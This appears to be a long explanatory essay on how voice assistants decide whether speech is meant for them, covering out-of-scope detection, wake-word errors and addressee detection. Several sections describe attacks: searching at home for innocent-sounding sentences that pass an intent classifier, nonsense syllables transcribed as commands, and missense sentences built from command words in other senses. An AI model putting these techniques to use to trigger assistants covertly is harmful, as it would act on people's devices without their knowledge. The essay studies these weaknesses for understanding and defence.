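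Results on real customers' requests are more uneven. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) tested 22 current models on requests from customers of businesses that use Dialpad, a telephone and contact-centre company. Of the 762 requests in the intent test, 144 matched none of the intents on offer. Google's Gemini-Decision-1 recognised 87 per cent of these and Gemini 3.8 Flash 85 per cent, but most models recognised fewer than 40 per cent, and the weakest recognised only one request. Many of the models below 40 per cent were excellent at choosing the right intent when there was one. Jev, for example, did so for 92 per cent of the requests that had a matching intent, but recognised only 22 per cent of those that had none.

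Claude Haiku 5.5, a later model than the one Rodrigues and Vas tested, recognised only 29 per cent. The two tests used different instructions and different requests, so the gap has no single obvious cause. The number of intents is unlikely to explain it. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, a 2025 paper on group conversations, found that language models detected out-of-scope speech better when they had fewer intents to choose from, and the Dialpad lists had only 4 to 21 intents, compared with 150 in CLINC150. Prior training on CLINC150, which has been public since 2019, may have improved results on that test. Laskar and colleagues used private data partly because models may have been trained on public benchmarks.

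Zaera and colleagues also found real requests difficult to classify. When they sent every utterance from their commercial system to a small language model, it caught 40 per cent of the out-of-scope ones. Further training raised this to 70 per cent. For that training, they took genuine requests, offered the model only wrong intents, and taught it to answer "out of scope", so they did not need to collect irrelevant sentences. Even after the training, about half of the utterances the model rejected were requests that the system could have handled.

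Speed is another reason why language models have not replaced classifiers. In Rodrigues and Vas's test, Haiku typically took about a second to answer, while RoBERTa took 2.4 milliseconds. Zaera and colleagues proposed sending only the doubtful utterances to a language model. This avoids most of the delay, but the language model never checks utterances that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

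### Average error and chosen input

All these rates are averages over sentences that somebody collected without trying to fool the system. In symbols, a false-accept rate is

P(score(x) ≥ t)

where t is the threshold and x is an irrelevant utterance drawn at random from those that ordinary users produce. An attacker doesn't draw at random. The attacker needs a single sentence that scores at least t and that people in the room take to be about something else.

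The high threshold in the invented example accepted 2 of 50 irrelevant utterances, a rate of 4 per cent. Someone who tried 50 random irrelevant sentences would have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one that passed (1 − 0.96⁵⁰). If the rate were a hundred times lower, the search would take about 2,500 tries on average. The attacker can buy the same speaker, open the same skill and run the search at home. A classifier gives the same words the same score each time, so until the maker updates it, a sentence that passes at home should usually pass elsewhere if the speaker hears it correctly. Once the attacker has found such a sentence, the attack can therefore work nearly every time, even if the measured error rate is 4 per cent or 0.04 per cent.

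An attacker can also avoid a slow random search by starting from words that are likely to count towards the intent and building an innocent-sounding sentence around them. Some of the sentences that Bispham and colleagues crafted got past FallbackIntent.

High confidence offers less protection than it seems to. In the Dialpad test, Jev was right 97.1 per cent of the time when it gave its chosen intent a probability of at least 0.9, but in 12 of its 14 errors at that level, it assigned an intent to a request that had none. Those 12 requests were about 8 per cent of all the requests without an intent, and they came from customers who presumably weren't trying to deceive anyone.

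Rafe and Das also chose thresholds by a method that guarantees, with 90 per cent confidence, an error rate of no more than 5 per cent. Jev then accepted only 53 per cent of the CLINC150 requests, down from 93 per cent without the guarantee. Even this guarantee assumes that future requests will resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and an attacker has good reason to send requests that differ from them.

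A low false-accept rate still makes the attacker's search harder, especially as the sentence has to sound natural enough not to alarm anyone. But the rate, which comes from a test on randomly collected requests, doesn't measure how hard the search is. That depends on how easily someone can guess which sentences score highly.

A fixed list of accepted sentences would limit an attacker more directly. Amazon already uses such lists for most of its built-in intents, such as those for stopping and cancelling, which respond only to an exact match with a listed phrase. Even an added "please" can prevent a match. Custom intents, the kind a bank would write for payments, have no such restriction. If a bank could require exact matches for payments, an attacker would have to make the recogniser produce one of the listed phrases, and a remark about something else would no longer be enough. Customers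 would also have to remember the phrases, the inconvenience Amazon set out to remove with Alexa+.

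## Recognising speech that was not addressed to the assistant

A remark between spouses, such as "turn off the light", can pass a check for out-of-scope utterances even though nobody was talking to the assistant. Conversely, a child who recites a poem to Alexa is talking to the device, but an assistant with a fixed list of intents has none for poems.

| | Within the assistant's range | Outside it |
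|---|---|---|
| Addressed to the assistant | "Alexa, turn off the light" | A poem recited to Alexa |
| Not addressed to it | "Turn off the light", said to a spouse | Gossip about the neighbours |

Out-of-scope detection separates the two columns, but separating the rows takes evidence about whom the speaker was talking to. That evidence matters more as assistants become more capable, because fewer stray remarks fall outside their range. An assistant built on a language model, for example, can discuss poems and perhaps the neighbours.

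### Wake words and their errors

The wake word is the most reliable sign that speech is meant for a device, but the detector may mistake another sound for it, or somebody may say it without talking to the device.

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) measured both in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*. They placed 11 smart speakers about a metre from a loudspeaker in a soundproof chamber and attached a light sensor to each device to detect when its indicator lit up. They played 13 sets of English recordings, each 24 hours long, including television series, news broadcasts and collections of read speech. To confirm each activation, they replayed the passage ten times. They separately counted the cases in which someone had actually said the wake word.

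| Wake word | Accidental triggers in 13 days of audio | Times somebody said the wake word |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 198 | 0 |
| Alexa | 100 | 6 |
| Computer | 80 | 43 |
| Amazon | 67 | 67 |
| Echo | 43 | 9 |
| OK Google or Hey Google | 23 | 0 |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 2 |

"Alexa" had about one accidental trigger for every three hours of audio, and "Hey Siri" had one for every 35 hours. Most came from similar-sounding words, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa" and "a city" for "Hey Siri", though a car horn in *The Simpsons* also set off "Alexa".

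A better sound detector would not solve the problem with "Amazon", because even a perfect one would have woken the device every time somebody said the word. Of the 67 times somebody said it, 62 were in news programmes discussing the company or fires in the rainforest. People rarely say "Hey Siri" unless they are talking to a device, so a longer phrase is better evidence of whom they are addressing.

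Schönherr and colleagues also examined the software of a first-generation Amazon Echo. Its detector gave each sound a score between 0 and 1 and woke the device at 0.57. The threshold dropped to 0.43 while the Echo was playing music or on a call, presumably because the extra noise made genuine wake words harder to detect. A larger model on Amazon's servers then checked for the wake word again and could stop the stream within a second or two, but the servers had already received that much sound from the room. All the major makers used such second checks, but for many wake words these missed roughly half of the accidental triggers. Microsoft's let through only 8 of 197.

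*When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues, 2020) describes a second experiment from that period, in which researchers played 134 hours of Netflix series to smart speakers, in most cases 12 times. A Cortana speaker and an Echo set to the wake word "Echo" woke most often, at an average of 0.40 times an hour. The highest rate for a single series was 0.95 an hour, for a Google Home Mini during *The West Wing*. These results replaced preliminary ones that newspapers had reported as up to 19 recordings a day.

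Dubois and colleagues measured 0.38 activations an hour for Apple's HomePod, while the figures from Schönherr's team work out at about 0.03. Their methods probably explain part of the gap. Dubois's team included activations that happened only once, and most activations occurred in fewer than a quarter of the repetitions. Schönherr's team kept only those that recurred on replay. A household experiences both kinds, so the higher figure is probably closer to what an owner would notice. At 0.4 an hour, four hours of television a day would activate a device once or twice. Both studies tested software from 2019 and 2020, which the makers have since updated.

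### Tone and wording

People talk differently to machines than to each other. Shriberg, Stolcke and colleagues (2012), in *Learning when to listen*, recorded people speaking both to a computer and to one another, and tested whether software could distinguish the two. They reported equal error rates, which are measured at the threshold where a system accepts the same percentage of speech meant for someone else as it rejects of speech meant for it. At an equal error rate of 10 per cent, the system accepts 10 of every 100 remarks meant for someone else and rejects 10 of every 100 genuine requests.

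The software had an equal error rate of 23.1 per cent using only the transcribed words, 12.6 per cent using only prosody (the pitch, loudness and rhythm of speech), and 11.1 per cent using both. Much of the poor result from words alone was due to the recogniser, which got 19 per cent of the words wrong. With perfect transcripts, the equal error rate was 10.2 per cent using only words and 6.7 per cent using both.

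Wording worked well for commands, but the software confused freely phrased requests with conversation between people. Prosody removed many of these confusions, apparently because people changed how they spoke when they turned from a person to the computer. Shriberg, Stolcke and Ravuri studied two of these changes, rhythm and vocal effort, in *Addressee Detection for Dialog Systems Using Temporal and Spectral Dimensions*. People tend to speak to a device more loudly, slowly and deliberately, and at a higher pitch.

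In *Device-directed Utterance Detection*, Mallidi, Maas and colleagues (2018) at Amazon added a third kind of evidence, the recogniser's uncertainty. A recogniser easily transcribes "play popular music", but a fragment of somebody else's conversation often produces many competing transcripts, none much better than the rest. The researchers trained a classifier on 350,000 utterances recorded by devices in real use. Using uncertainty alone, it had an equal error rate of 9.3 per cent, compared with 10.9 for sound and 20.1 for words. Combining all three lowered the rate to 5.2 per cent. One of the utterances not meant for the device was "talk to alexa but we're talking to danny right now", which contains a wake word.

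Mallidi and colleagues noticed that speech addressed to the assistant consisted largely of short phrases with similar words, while other speech was looser and less grammatical. That difference may be shrinking, because Amazon and Google now encourage users to talk to their assistants as they would to a person. If people do so, their wording will be a less reliable sign of whom they are addressing.

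### Follow-up windows and Apple's language models

In a follow-up window, such as Google's Continued Conversation, the assistant lacks the wake word, its best evidence that speech is meant for it. Much of Apple's recent published research addresses this problem. *A Multimodal Approach to Device-Directed Speech Detection with Large Language Models* (2024) explored whether users could drop the wake word altogether. A language model given both sound and words had an equal error rate up to 39 per cent lower than one given only words, and up to 61 per cent lower than one given only sound.

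The previous request also helps show whether a remark is meant for the assistant. "Turn it up a bit" could be meant for anyone, but straight after "play music" it is probably meant for the assistant. Rudovic, Dighe and colleagues (2024), in *Device-Directed Speech Detection for Follow-up Conversations Using Large Language Models*, tested this on recordings of 1,300 people who used an assistant while working together on tasks such as crosswords. Only about one follow-up remark in five was meant for the device. They set the threshold so that the system rejected 10 per cent of these genuine follow-ups. At that setting, a trained language model wrongly accepted 8.3 per cent of the remarks not meant for the device when it judged the remark alone, and 4.8 per cent when it also had the previous request.

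The training was essential, because when Rudovic and colleagues gave the language model only written instructions, it wrongly accepted 46.7 per cent of unaddressed remarks. Adding the previous request raised this to 74.7 per cent. They used Vicuna, a small model that was already old in 2024, so a current model might follow such instructions much better.

Audio language models needed training to recognise addressed speech too. In *SELMA*, Wagner, Churchill and colleagues (2025) started with a publicly available model whose equal error rate on this task was 51.7 per cent, no better than chance. Training reduced it to 7.78 per cent. The same model also checked for the wake word, with an equal error rate of 0.12 per cent.

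These models are too large for many devices. In *Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Device-Directed Speech Detection*, Chi, Pesce and colleagues (2025) trained a model of about 5 million parameters to imitate one of 79 million. They tested it on requests with a two-word wake phrase, requests with a single wake word, and follow-ups with neither.

| Study | Speech tested | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
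| Shriberg and colleagues, 2012 | Talk among people using a computer together | 11.1% |
| Mallidi and colleagues, 2018 | Utterances recorded by Amazon's devices | 5.2% |
| Wagner and colleagues, 2025 | Wake phrase | 0.12% |
| Wagner and colleagues, 2025 | Addressed speech, wake phrase not required | 7.78% |
| Chi and colleagues, 2025 | Two-word wake phrase | 1.05% |
| Chi and colleagues, 2025 | One-word wake phrase | 4.19% |
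| Chi and colleagues, 2025 | Follow-ups without a wake phrase | 8.70% |

The studies used different recordings, so the table doesn't show that Apple's 2025 detectors were worse than Amazon's 2018 detectors. Comparisons within a study are safer. In the test by Chi's team, the error rate was about eight times higher for follow-ups than for requests with the two-word phrase.

### Gaze and the last few seconds

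Some remarks, such as "turn that on" and "do it again", sound the same whoever they are meant for (Kim, Anjum and colleagues, 2026, *Selective Attention System (SAS)*). The system described in the paper, made by Attention Labs, decides before any transcription whether to pass speech on. It keeps track of the last eight seconds, and is more likely to accept an ambiguous remark if somebody has just spoken to the device and less likely to if people have been talking among themselves.

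The system can also use a camera to see which way people are looking and how they are standing. Kim and colleagues measured its performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a system accepts speech not meant for it or misses speech that is. The camera raised F1 from 0.86 to 0.95. It helped most with four people in a noisy room, and hardly at all with one person in a quiet one. Without the record of the last few seconds, F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.57. The company tested its own product on its own recordings and deliberately included many ambiguous remarks, so the effect would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

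At its usual threshold, the system wrongly accepted 2.1 per cent of unaddressed speech, or 7.8 per cent when a television was on. The most common cause was television characters asking each other questions. A higher threshold reduced the television figure to 3.4 per cent, but the system then missed another 6 per cent of genuine requests.

Even an error rate of 2.1 per cent causes trouble if most speech in a room isn't meant for the device. Kim's team assume a home with 100 stretches of speech an hour, of which 8 are for the device. Their system would accept 7.4 of those 8 and 1.9 of the other 92, so about 80 per cent of the speech it accepted would be meant for it. With a television on, the error rate is higher. The system would then accept about 7 of the other 92, and only half of the speech it accepted would be meant for it.

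The system meets the threshold worked out earlier for playing a song (0.17) even with the television on, but falls short of the one for making a payment (0.95) even with it off. If Apple's small follow-up model had an error rate of 8.7 per cent in the same home and listened all day, it would accept more stray remarks than genuine requests, which is a good reason to keep follow-up windows to a few seconds.

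An assistant can also check again after transcribing the speech. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026) describes such a check, built at Samsung's research laboratory in California. A language model receives the transcript and descriptions of the sound and of what the device was doing, then judges whether the user meant to wake the device. The system also learns from users' reactions. If the assistant answers and the user says "stop" or "I didn't ask you", the system stores a description of the conditions and uses it to judge similar cases later.

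Saraswat and colleagues tested the system on 3,667 interactions with a commercial assistant, including 1,309 false wake-ups. At a threshold of 0.90, it stopped 41 per cent of the false wake-ups. It refused 2 per cent of genuine requests in clean recordings and 6.5 per cent in difficult ones, which had noise or other problems. Without the stored descriptions and at a slightly lower threshold, the language model stopped 55 per cent of false wake-ups but refused 21 per cent of genuine requests in the difficult recordings. All the false wake-ups had already got past the wake-word detector, so they were harder to tell from genuine requests than a random sample of household speech would be. But the researchers had used some of the test recordings to build the stored descriptions, which may have made the results look better than they should.

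Some conversational models decide for themselves when to stay silent, and *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026) lists several new tests of that ability.

### Accidents, a stunt and the missing attacks

In January 2017, the San Diego television presenter Jim Patton was discussing a child who had ordered a dollhouse through Alexa. After he repeated the child's words on air, viewers reported that their own Echo devices had tried to order dollhouses. His words included the wake word and a task Alexa could perform, but he was talking to his audience.

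In May 2018, a family in Portland, Oregon, learned that their Echo had recorded a private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. Amazon explained that the device had mistaken a word in the conversation for "Alexa" and later words for a request to send a message. It asked aloud who should receive the message, matched part of the conversation to a name in the family's contacts, asked for confirmation, and took another word as "right". The chain of events was unlikely, as Amazon said, but each error made the next one possible. The false wake-up made the device listen for a request, and each question it asked led it to interpret the next words as an answer.

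Speech meant for one assistant can also activate others, as happened at Meta's developer conference in September 2025. During a cooking demonstration of the company's smart glasses, the assistant skipped ahead in the recipe and the presenter gave up. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, later explained that when the presenter said "Hey Meta, start Live AI", the feature started on every pair of the glasses in the building. Meta had directed all that traffic to one development server, which couldn't handle it. The presenter was addressing only his own glasses, but tone and wording can't show which of several identical devices a person means.

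On 12 April 2017, Burger King deliberately triggered viewers' Google Home speakers with a 15-second television advertisement that ended with an actor saying "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?" The speakers read out the start of Wikipedia's article on the Whopper, which the company's marketing staff had apparently edited beforehand. Other people soon vandalised the article, so some speakers read out insults. Google stopped its devices from answering the question, and Burger King withdrew the advertisement within a day.

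Researchers have demonstrated many attacks, but there appears to be no well-attested public report of a criminal using hidden or broadcast speech to make a stranger's assistant act. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because the victim of a missense attack would have heard nothing suspicious and might find only an ordinary-looking command in the assistant's history. But criminals may have had little reason to try, since fraudulent emails reach far more people at less cost.

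The wake word, which Bispham and colleagues left out of their test on Alexa, does little to prevent such an attack. Schönherr's team used a pronouncing dictionary to find words that sounded similar to each wake word, had a computer speak them, and found false triggers for every smart speaker they tested. Dubois's team warned that advertisers or online video makers could use such words to wake devices without viewers suspecting it was deliberate.

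Detecting addressed speech would not have stopped the Burger King advert, because the actor was talking to the device and sounded like it. A missense attack might be harder to get past a detector, because the hidden command has to sound like ordinary conversation to avoid suspicion, and the detector is trained to reject ordinary conversation. A command recorded in the slow, clear voice people use for machines may get through but sound odd to people in the room. As with out-of-scope detection, the published error rates don't show how much this would hinder an attacker who can search for a recording that works.

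### The makers' responses

Amazon used acoustic fingerprinting, which recognises a particular recording from a compact description of its sound, to keep broadcasts from triggering its devices. In 2020 the first-generation Echo stored 50 fingerprints, most of them of Amazon's own current advertisements, and received about 40 new ones each week. The company's servers compared incoming sound with a larger collection. Live television can't be fingerprinted in advance, so the servers also checked whether the same sound had woken many devices at once, as happens when a popular programme includes the wake word, and signalled those devices to stop. This check suits a case like the dollhouse broadcast but wouldn't help against a recording that an attacker plays in one home.

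Saleem (2026), in *Apple Modified The Frequencies Of Its WWDC 2026 Keynote*, reported that Apple had changed certain frequencies in its June 2026 presentation so that mentions of Siri wouldn't wake viewers' devices. According to Blake (2026), in *An Apple Siri mystery has been solved by an audio engineer*, an engineer worked this out from a spectrogram, a picture of the frequencies in a sound. A method like this depends on the broadcaster's cooperation, and an attacker would leave the sound unaltered.

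A Google update that month made Gemini for Home better at rejecting false wake words and at ignoring background speech during Continued Conversation, according to McNeal (2026), in *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant*. Users can also now close the follow-up window by saying "stop" or "no thanks". McNeal gives no error rates, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Accidental activation remains common enough that Engadget published a guide for iPhone owners on 5 December 2026, *Stop Accidentally Triggering Siri By Changing These Accessibility Settings* (James, 2026).

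False wake-ups have also cost the makers money. At the end of 2024, Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a class action by owners who said that Siri had recorded private conversations after accidental activations and that Apple had disclosed the recordings to others. In January 2026, Google agreed to pay $68 million in a similar case about Google Assistant. Both companies denied wrongdoing, and because they settled, no court decided how often their devices had recorded people by mistake. The owners sued over the recordings, so a false wake-up can cost the maker money even if the assistant never carries out a command.

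## Unrelated sentences and nonsense accepted as commands

In the years up to 2020, Bispham and her colleagues at Oxford looked for speech that an assistant would accept as a command but people would not. They played meaningless syllables to Google Assistant and sentences about electrical relays and anchors to Alexa. Google and Amazon have since updated or replaced the software involved, so the success rates are out of date. The experiments are still the most direct test of the argument that an assistant treats whatever it receives as relevant.

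### Sorting attacks by what people hear

*A taxonomy of attacks via the speech interface* (Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith, 2018) sorts attacks on voice assistants by what a person in the room would hear. An overt attack is a plain command, like the one in the Burger King advertisement. A covert attack hides the command in another sound or makes it inaudible.

| What people hear | Kind of attack | What the attack exploits |
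|---|---|---|
| A plain command | Overt | A microphone that picks up anyone's voice |
| Nothing | Silent | A microphone that responds to frequencies people can't hear |
| Noise | Noise | Speech recognition |
| Music | Music | Speech recognition |
| Meaningless syllables | Nonsense | Speech recognition |
| Ordinary speech about something else | Missense | Speech recognition or natural language understanding |

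Other researchers had already hidden commands in noise by 2016 and in inaudible sound by 2017. Existing missense attacks misled the speech recogniser. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner altered recordings so that people heard one sentence and the recogniser transcribed another. Bispham and colleagues wanted the recogniser to transcribe exactly the words people heard, and the natural language understanding system to misinterpret them. They knew of no earlier attack of this type on a voice assistant.

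The taxonomy depends on the listener, so one recording can belong to two categories. Some people who heard the nonsense syllables thought they were a foreign language, and one wrote down "Je du blanc". Bispham suggested that a sentence in one language might pass for a command in another. It would then be a missense attack for listeners who spoke the first language and a nonsense attack for those who didn't.

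In both lines of work, the attacker can see how the assistant responds but not how it works inside, just like anyone who buys a smart speaker. Bispham, Janse van Rensburg and colleagues call such attacks "black-box" in *Black-Box Attacks via the Speech Interface Using Linguistically Crafted Input*.

### Nonsense syllables and Google Assistant

As a preliminary check, the researchers said "voo terg spron" to Google Assistant three times, and it transcribed the phrase as "bedtime song", "who text Rob" and "blue tux prom". In all their tests, the assistant either transcribed nonsense as real words or indicated that it hadn't understood.

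*Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant* (Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith, 2018) tested whether nonsense could trigger a particular command. The researchers chose short commands, such as "turn on light" and "what's my name", and had a computer speak meaningless words that rhymed with them. Google Assistant transcribed one of these recordings, "smots kai spaim", as "what's my name" and told the researchers the user's name.

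When the researchers supplied the recordings as audio files, with no loudspeaker or room noise, only 15 of about 200 attempts passed for "Hey Google". Of about 2,000 more, 15 triggered a command, three for each of five commands. The researchers then joined every successful imitation of "Hey Google" to every successful imitation of a command, and played the resulting 225 recordings from a phone to a microphone. Four worked, one switching on a light and three turning it red. All four began with the same imitation of the wake phrase, "tay dooble", and they did not always work when played again.

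Some nonsense is accepted as a command because the recogniser favours likely phrases. No words fit nonsense well, so a phrase's likelihood affects the result more than it does with real speech. Suppose that "some months cause pain" fits "smots kai spaim" ten times as well as "what's my name" does, but that people are a thousand times more likely to say "what's my name" to an assistant. Under the rule that selected "balance" over "valance", "what's my name" then scores 100 times as high as "some months cause pain".

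The two phrases are real, although the figures are invented. The researchers used a developer version of Google Assistant, which displayed provisional transcripts as the sound came in. For "smots kai spaim", these included "summer", "what's on Sky", "some months cause pain" and "what's my car's paint". The final transcript was "what's my name".

In a later experiment, Google Assistant transcribed a recording of "grurn thight voo" as "turn light blue", the intended command, but transcribed one of "skurn thight voo" as "screen side view". The syllable "thight" became "light" in the first and "side" in the second, even though only the opening sound of the phrase differed. The recogniser must therefore have been choosing among whole phrases.

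Natural language understanding then compensated for some of the remaining errors. Google Assistant transcribed one recording as "turn right to Red" and turned the light red, even though the transcript didn't mention a light. Other nonsense was transcribed as real phrases unrelated to any of the commands, and the assistant often searched the web for them. Because an assistant can fall back on a web search, it has to reject few transcripts.

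Bispham and colleagues asked 20 native English speakers what they heard in 12 of the successful recordings, and included two ordinary greetings to check that they were paying attention. Seventeen gave usable answers. Eight of them found no meaning in any of the 12 recordings. Three recognised "turn on light" in one recording, but nobody recognised "Hey Google" or any other command. In their discussion, the researchers overlook those three and write that no listener heard a command in the successful recordings.

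Like the software, some listeners tried to fit real words to the strange sounds. One wrote "smoking cause pain", which is close to one of Google Assistant's provisional guesses. But people can also decide that sounds are gibberish, and one listener wrote down the syllables as "hurn glights grew". Bispham noted that, ironically, this ability may protect the attacker, because a person who has dismissed a sound as gibberish stops looking for a command in it.

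### Six months later, and a second experiment

After six months, Bispham tried the audio files again. Eight of the 15 imitations of "Hey Google" and eight of the 15 imitations of commands had stopped working. However, 40 recordings that had failed before now produced a command, and the true number may have been higher because Bispham counted an old failure as a success only if the transcript now matched the command exactly. Of those 40, 24 produced "who am I", a command that no recording had successfully imitated in the first round.

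Google had presumably retrained its recogniser in the meantime. Retraining changed which sounds the recogniser accepted as commands, so it removed some weaknesses and created others. This made old recordings unreliable for attackers, but it also meant that Google couldn't rely on an update to fix the problem.

Bispham then ran a larger experiment in which some recordings kept one or more real words from the command. She also changed the synthetic voice and built new recordings from ones that had already succeeded, instead of picking syllables at random. As audio files, the fully disguised commands succeeded 12 per cent of the time for "who am I", 64 per cent for "turn light blue" and somewhere in between for three others, compared with about 1 per cent in the first experiment. She found none that worked for "turn light red".

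Very little of this improvement remained when the recordings were played over loudspeakers. Of 40 recordings, four triggered the whole command, and all four contained at least one real word. Three obtained the user's name and one switched on the light. One fully disguised recording woke the assistant but didn't trigger the command.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings played through the air | 225 | 40 |
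| Whole command triggered | 4 (1.8%) | 4 (10%) |
| Of those, fully disguised | 4 | 0 |

Six people listened to each set of recordings in the second experiment. For the fully disguised commands, listeners reported no meaning in 29 of 30 answers. The recordings that had worked were less well disguised. In one, nonsense replaced four of the five words, and four of the six listeners still recognised part of the command. In another, nonsense replaced only two words, and two of the five people who answered recognised the whole command.

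Bispham classed two of the four as fully effective covert attacks because no listener had recovered the entire command. This standard is generous, since someone who hears a synthetic voice say "Hey" and then half a question has good reason to check the smart speaker. But the listeners probably caught more than a person doing the washing-up would, because they were searching for meaning and heard the most disguised version of each command first, which gave them a hint for the later versions.

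The best evidence for a truly covert nonsense attack is therefore the four recordings from the first experiment. They show that the recogniser could turn gibberish into a command, but they were a poor practical method of attack because they did not reliably work more than once and meaningless syllables from a loudspeaker would attract attention.

### Command words in another sense

An ordinary sentence attracts less attention. For the missense attacks, Bispham and colleagues used the dummy banking skill from the "hedgehogs" test, with its confidence threshold switched on. They wrote sentences that kept either the grammatical form or some of the words of a genuine request but meant something else.

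The skill gave the account balance in response to "How much ice-cream do I have", "What is a three phase current balance protection relay" (a device that protects electrical equipment) and "What is a currant" (a dried fruit). It answered "I have spent my life doing this" with a list of transactions, and took "She didn't clear off on my account" as an instruction to pay a bill. It rejected "I lost my balance on the bank" and "The bill was passed".

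The question about the currant worked only because the recogniser transcribed "currant" as "current". In the other cases, the transcript was right and the skill still chose the wrong action. Bispham and colleagues describe six sentences that worked and two that didn't, but they don't report how many they tried, so the success rate is unknown. They also gave the skill only eight sample sentences for each intent, and acknowledged that a real bank would supply many more.

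Bispham's next test used a new Alexa skill and an assistant built on the open-source platform Rasa. Each had five banking intents, with 15 or 30 sample sentences per intent. The Alexa skill had its threshold, and the Rasa assistant had an extra intent trained on a large collection of unrelated sentences. Bispham typed the test sentences, which ruled out mishearing.

Both systems first passed a check in which they matched five new but genuine requests to the right intents and rejected five irrelevant sentences. Bispham concluded that they handled ordinary irrelevant speech robustly, but the five sentences were all versions of one remark, such as "I'll be back" and "be back in 5 minutes", and none shared a significant word with a banking request. The check therefore provides little evidence of how often the systems would reject other irrelevant speech.

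She then tried five sentences that reused words from a genuine request in a different sense.

| Sentence | Intent it was aimed at | Alexa skill | Rasa assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I kept my balance in the current" | Get balance | Accepted | Accepted |
| "The transactions were for show" | List transactions | Accepted | Rejected |
| "Bill of an anchor" | Pay bill | Accepted | Rejected |
| "We can't recall our product" | Reset password | Rejected | Rejected |
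| "Your card is an ace" | Block card | Accepted | Accepted |

The bill of an anchor is the pointed tip of its arm, a meaning few people know. The phrase about it shares only the word "bill" with "pay a bill for electricity", but the Alexa skill still accepted it as a request to pay a bill, presumably because no other word in the phrase matched a different intent. Blocking a bank card after a remark about an ace is the same kind of mistake.

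Sentences that kept the form of a request but changed one word worked less often. Two of five triggered the intended action on Alexa, and one of five did on Rasa. The one that worked on both was "tell me the correct balance", which didn't disguise the command, since most people would take it as a request for the balance. A third sentence, "show me all my mistakes", made the Alexa skill give the balance instead of the transactions.

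Each group had only five sentences, so the Rasa assistant's better results may be due to chance. The test does show that a threshold that rejected "I'll be back" every time still accepted four of the five sentences built from banking words, because it responded to the words and hardly at all to their meaning.

### Joke commands on a real Echo

A dummy skill is an easy target, so Bispham's main missense experiment used Alexa itself, running on a second-generation Echo Dot. She had no real banking service to attack, so she instead targeted 21 "Easter eggs", joke commands that Amazon's developers had hidden in Alexa. For example, Alexa answered "open the pod bay door" with a line adapted from *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

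The experiment would have been pointless if the jokes had needed exact wording, so Bispham checked beforehand and found that altered sentences also triggered five of them. Another trial sentence, "buy a coin for a flip", made Alexa add an item to the Amazon shopping basket instead of tossing a coin. Bispham saw this as a sign of the risk to systems that handle purchases, but Alexa's interpretation was fair because the sentence begins with "buy".

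Ten fluent English speakers then wrote a sentence for as many of the 21 commands as they could. Bispham gave them dictionary entries for unusual senses of the words, such as "tell" for an ancient mound and "real" for the Brazilian currency. She offered vouchers for the sets that reused the most words and added the fewest. One person read all the sentences aloud to the Echo from about 60 centimetres. Bispham kept a result only if Alexa had transcribed all the significant words correctly, so that each success would mean Alexa had misunderstood the sentence rather than misheard it.

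Of 147 valid attempts, 15 worked. "Open the door there's a pod in the bay" got the film quotation, and "It may force me to be with you" got the reply to "May the Force be with you". Most failures produced an apology or silence, but a few produced other mistaken responses. When asked "How much coin does a flip cost", Alexa replied that it didn't know the price of a bacterial protein.

The number of words a sentence shared with the command mattered most. Forty of the sentences contained every significant word of the command and no other significant words, and ten of these were accepted as commands.

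| | Worked | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All significant words reused, none added | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Some words left out or added | 5 | 102 | 5% |

The gap is probably not due to chance, although the same ten people wrote all the sentences and some commands may have been easier than others. Grammar and word order made no visible difference. About a third of both the successes and the failures kept the grammatical form of the original.

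Bispham reports in her summary that added words made up an average of 0.1 per cent of the significant words in successful sentences, compared with 29.8 per cent in failed ones. The average calculated from her list of the 15 successes is 9.6 per cent, so she appears to have printed the fraction 0.1 as a percentage. The share of added words was therefore about three times as high in failed sentences as in successful ones, rather than about 300 times.

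Only 10 per cent of the crafted sentences succeeded. Alexa rejected or misdirected the rest, so it did not treat everything said to it as relevant. Even so, at least one sentence worked for 12 of the 21 commands. The ten writers were amateurs who had one try at each command and could not test and improve their sentences.

Jokes were probably an easier target than payments would have been. An unwanted joke does the user almost no harm, so Amazon had no reason to set a strict threshold. The joke commands also contain words such as "woodchuck" and "scissors" that hardly any other command uses, so a sentence containing them has few other commands to match. Words such as "pay" and "account" may occur in several intents, which would make the outcome harder to control. The banking tests suggest that banking commands had the same weakness, but those tests used dummy systems with few sample sentences.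 Nobody in these experiments moved money or reached a real account.

### Whether anyone would notice

A missense attack has to mislead the assistant without alerting the people in the room. Bispham ran listening tests for her nonsense recordings but not for her missense experiments. Her argument that people would miss the hidden command relies on George Miller's observation that someone who hears a word in a clear context is aware of only one of its senses.

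Unlike a person, a classifier that counts words doesn't have to decide which meaning of a word is intended. "Current" adds to the score for "get balance" whether the subject is money, rivers or electricity. Bispham concluded that people's skill at working out meanings leaves them exposed, since someone less skilled might notice that "I kept my balance in the current" contains most of a banking request.

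Miller's point applies only where the context makes one sense clear, and many of the successful sentences lack such context. "Bill of an anchor" is a fragment, and "This real is life" and "It's a let, the dog's out" would puzzle anyone. The command was expected to go unnoticed because listeners would process the sentence automatically. A puzzled listener no longer does that, though they won't necessarily think of a voice assistant. Other sentences, such as "Are you more like cats or dogs", are so close to the original ("Do you like cats or dogs") that they barely disguise it.

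The wake word, which Bispham left out of the missense tests, is a larger problem for the attacker because people who hear it would expect a command to follow. After a phrase like "Alexa, open Target Bank", a remark about keeping one's balance in the current no longer sounds like it is about swimming.

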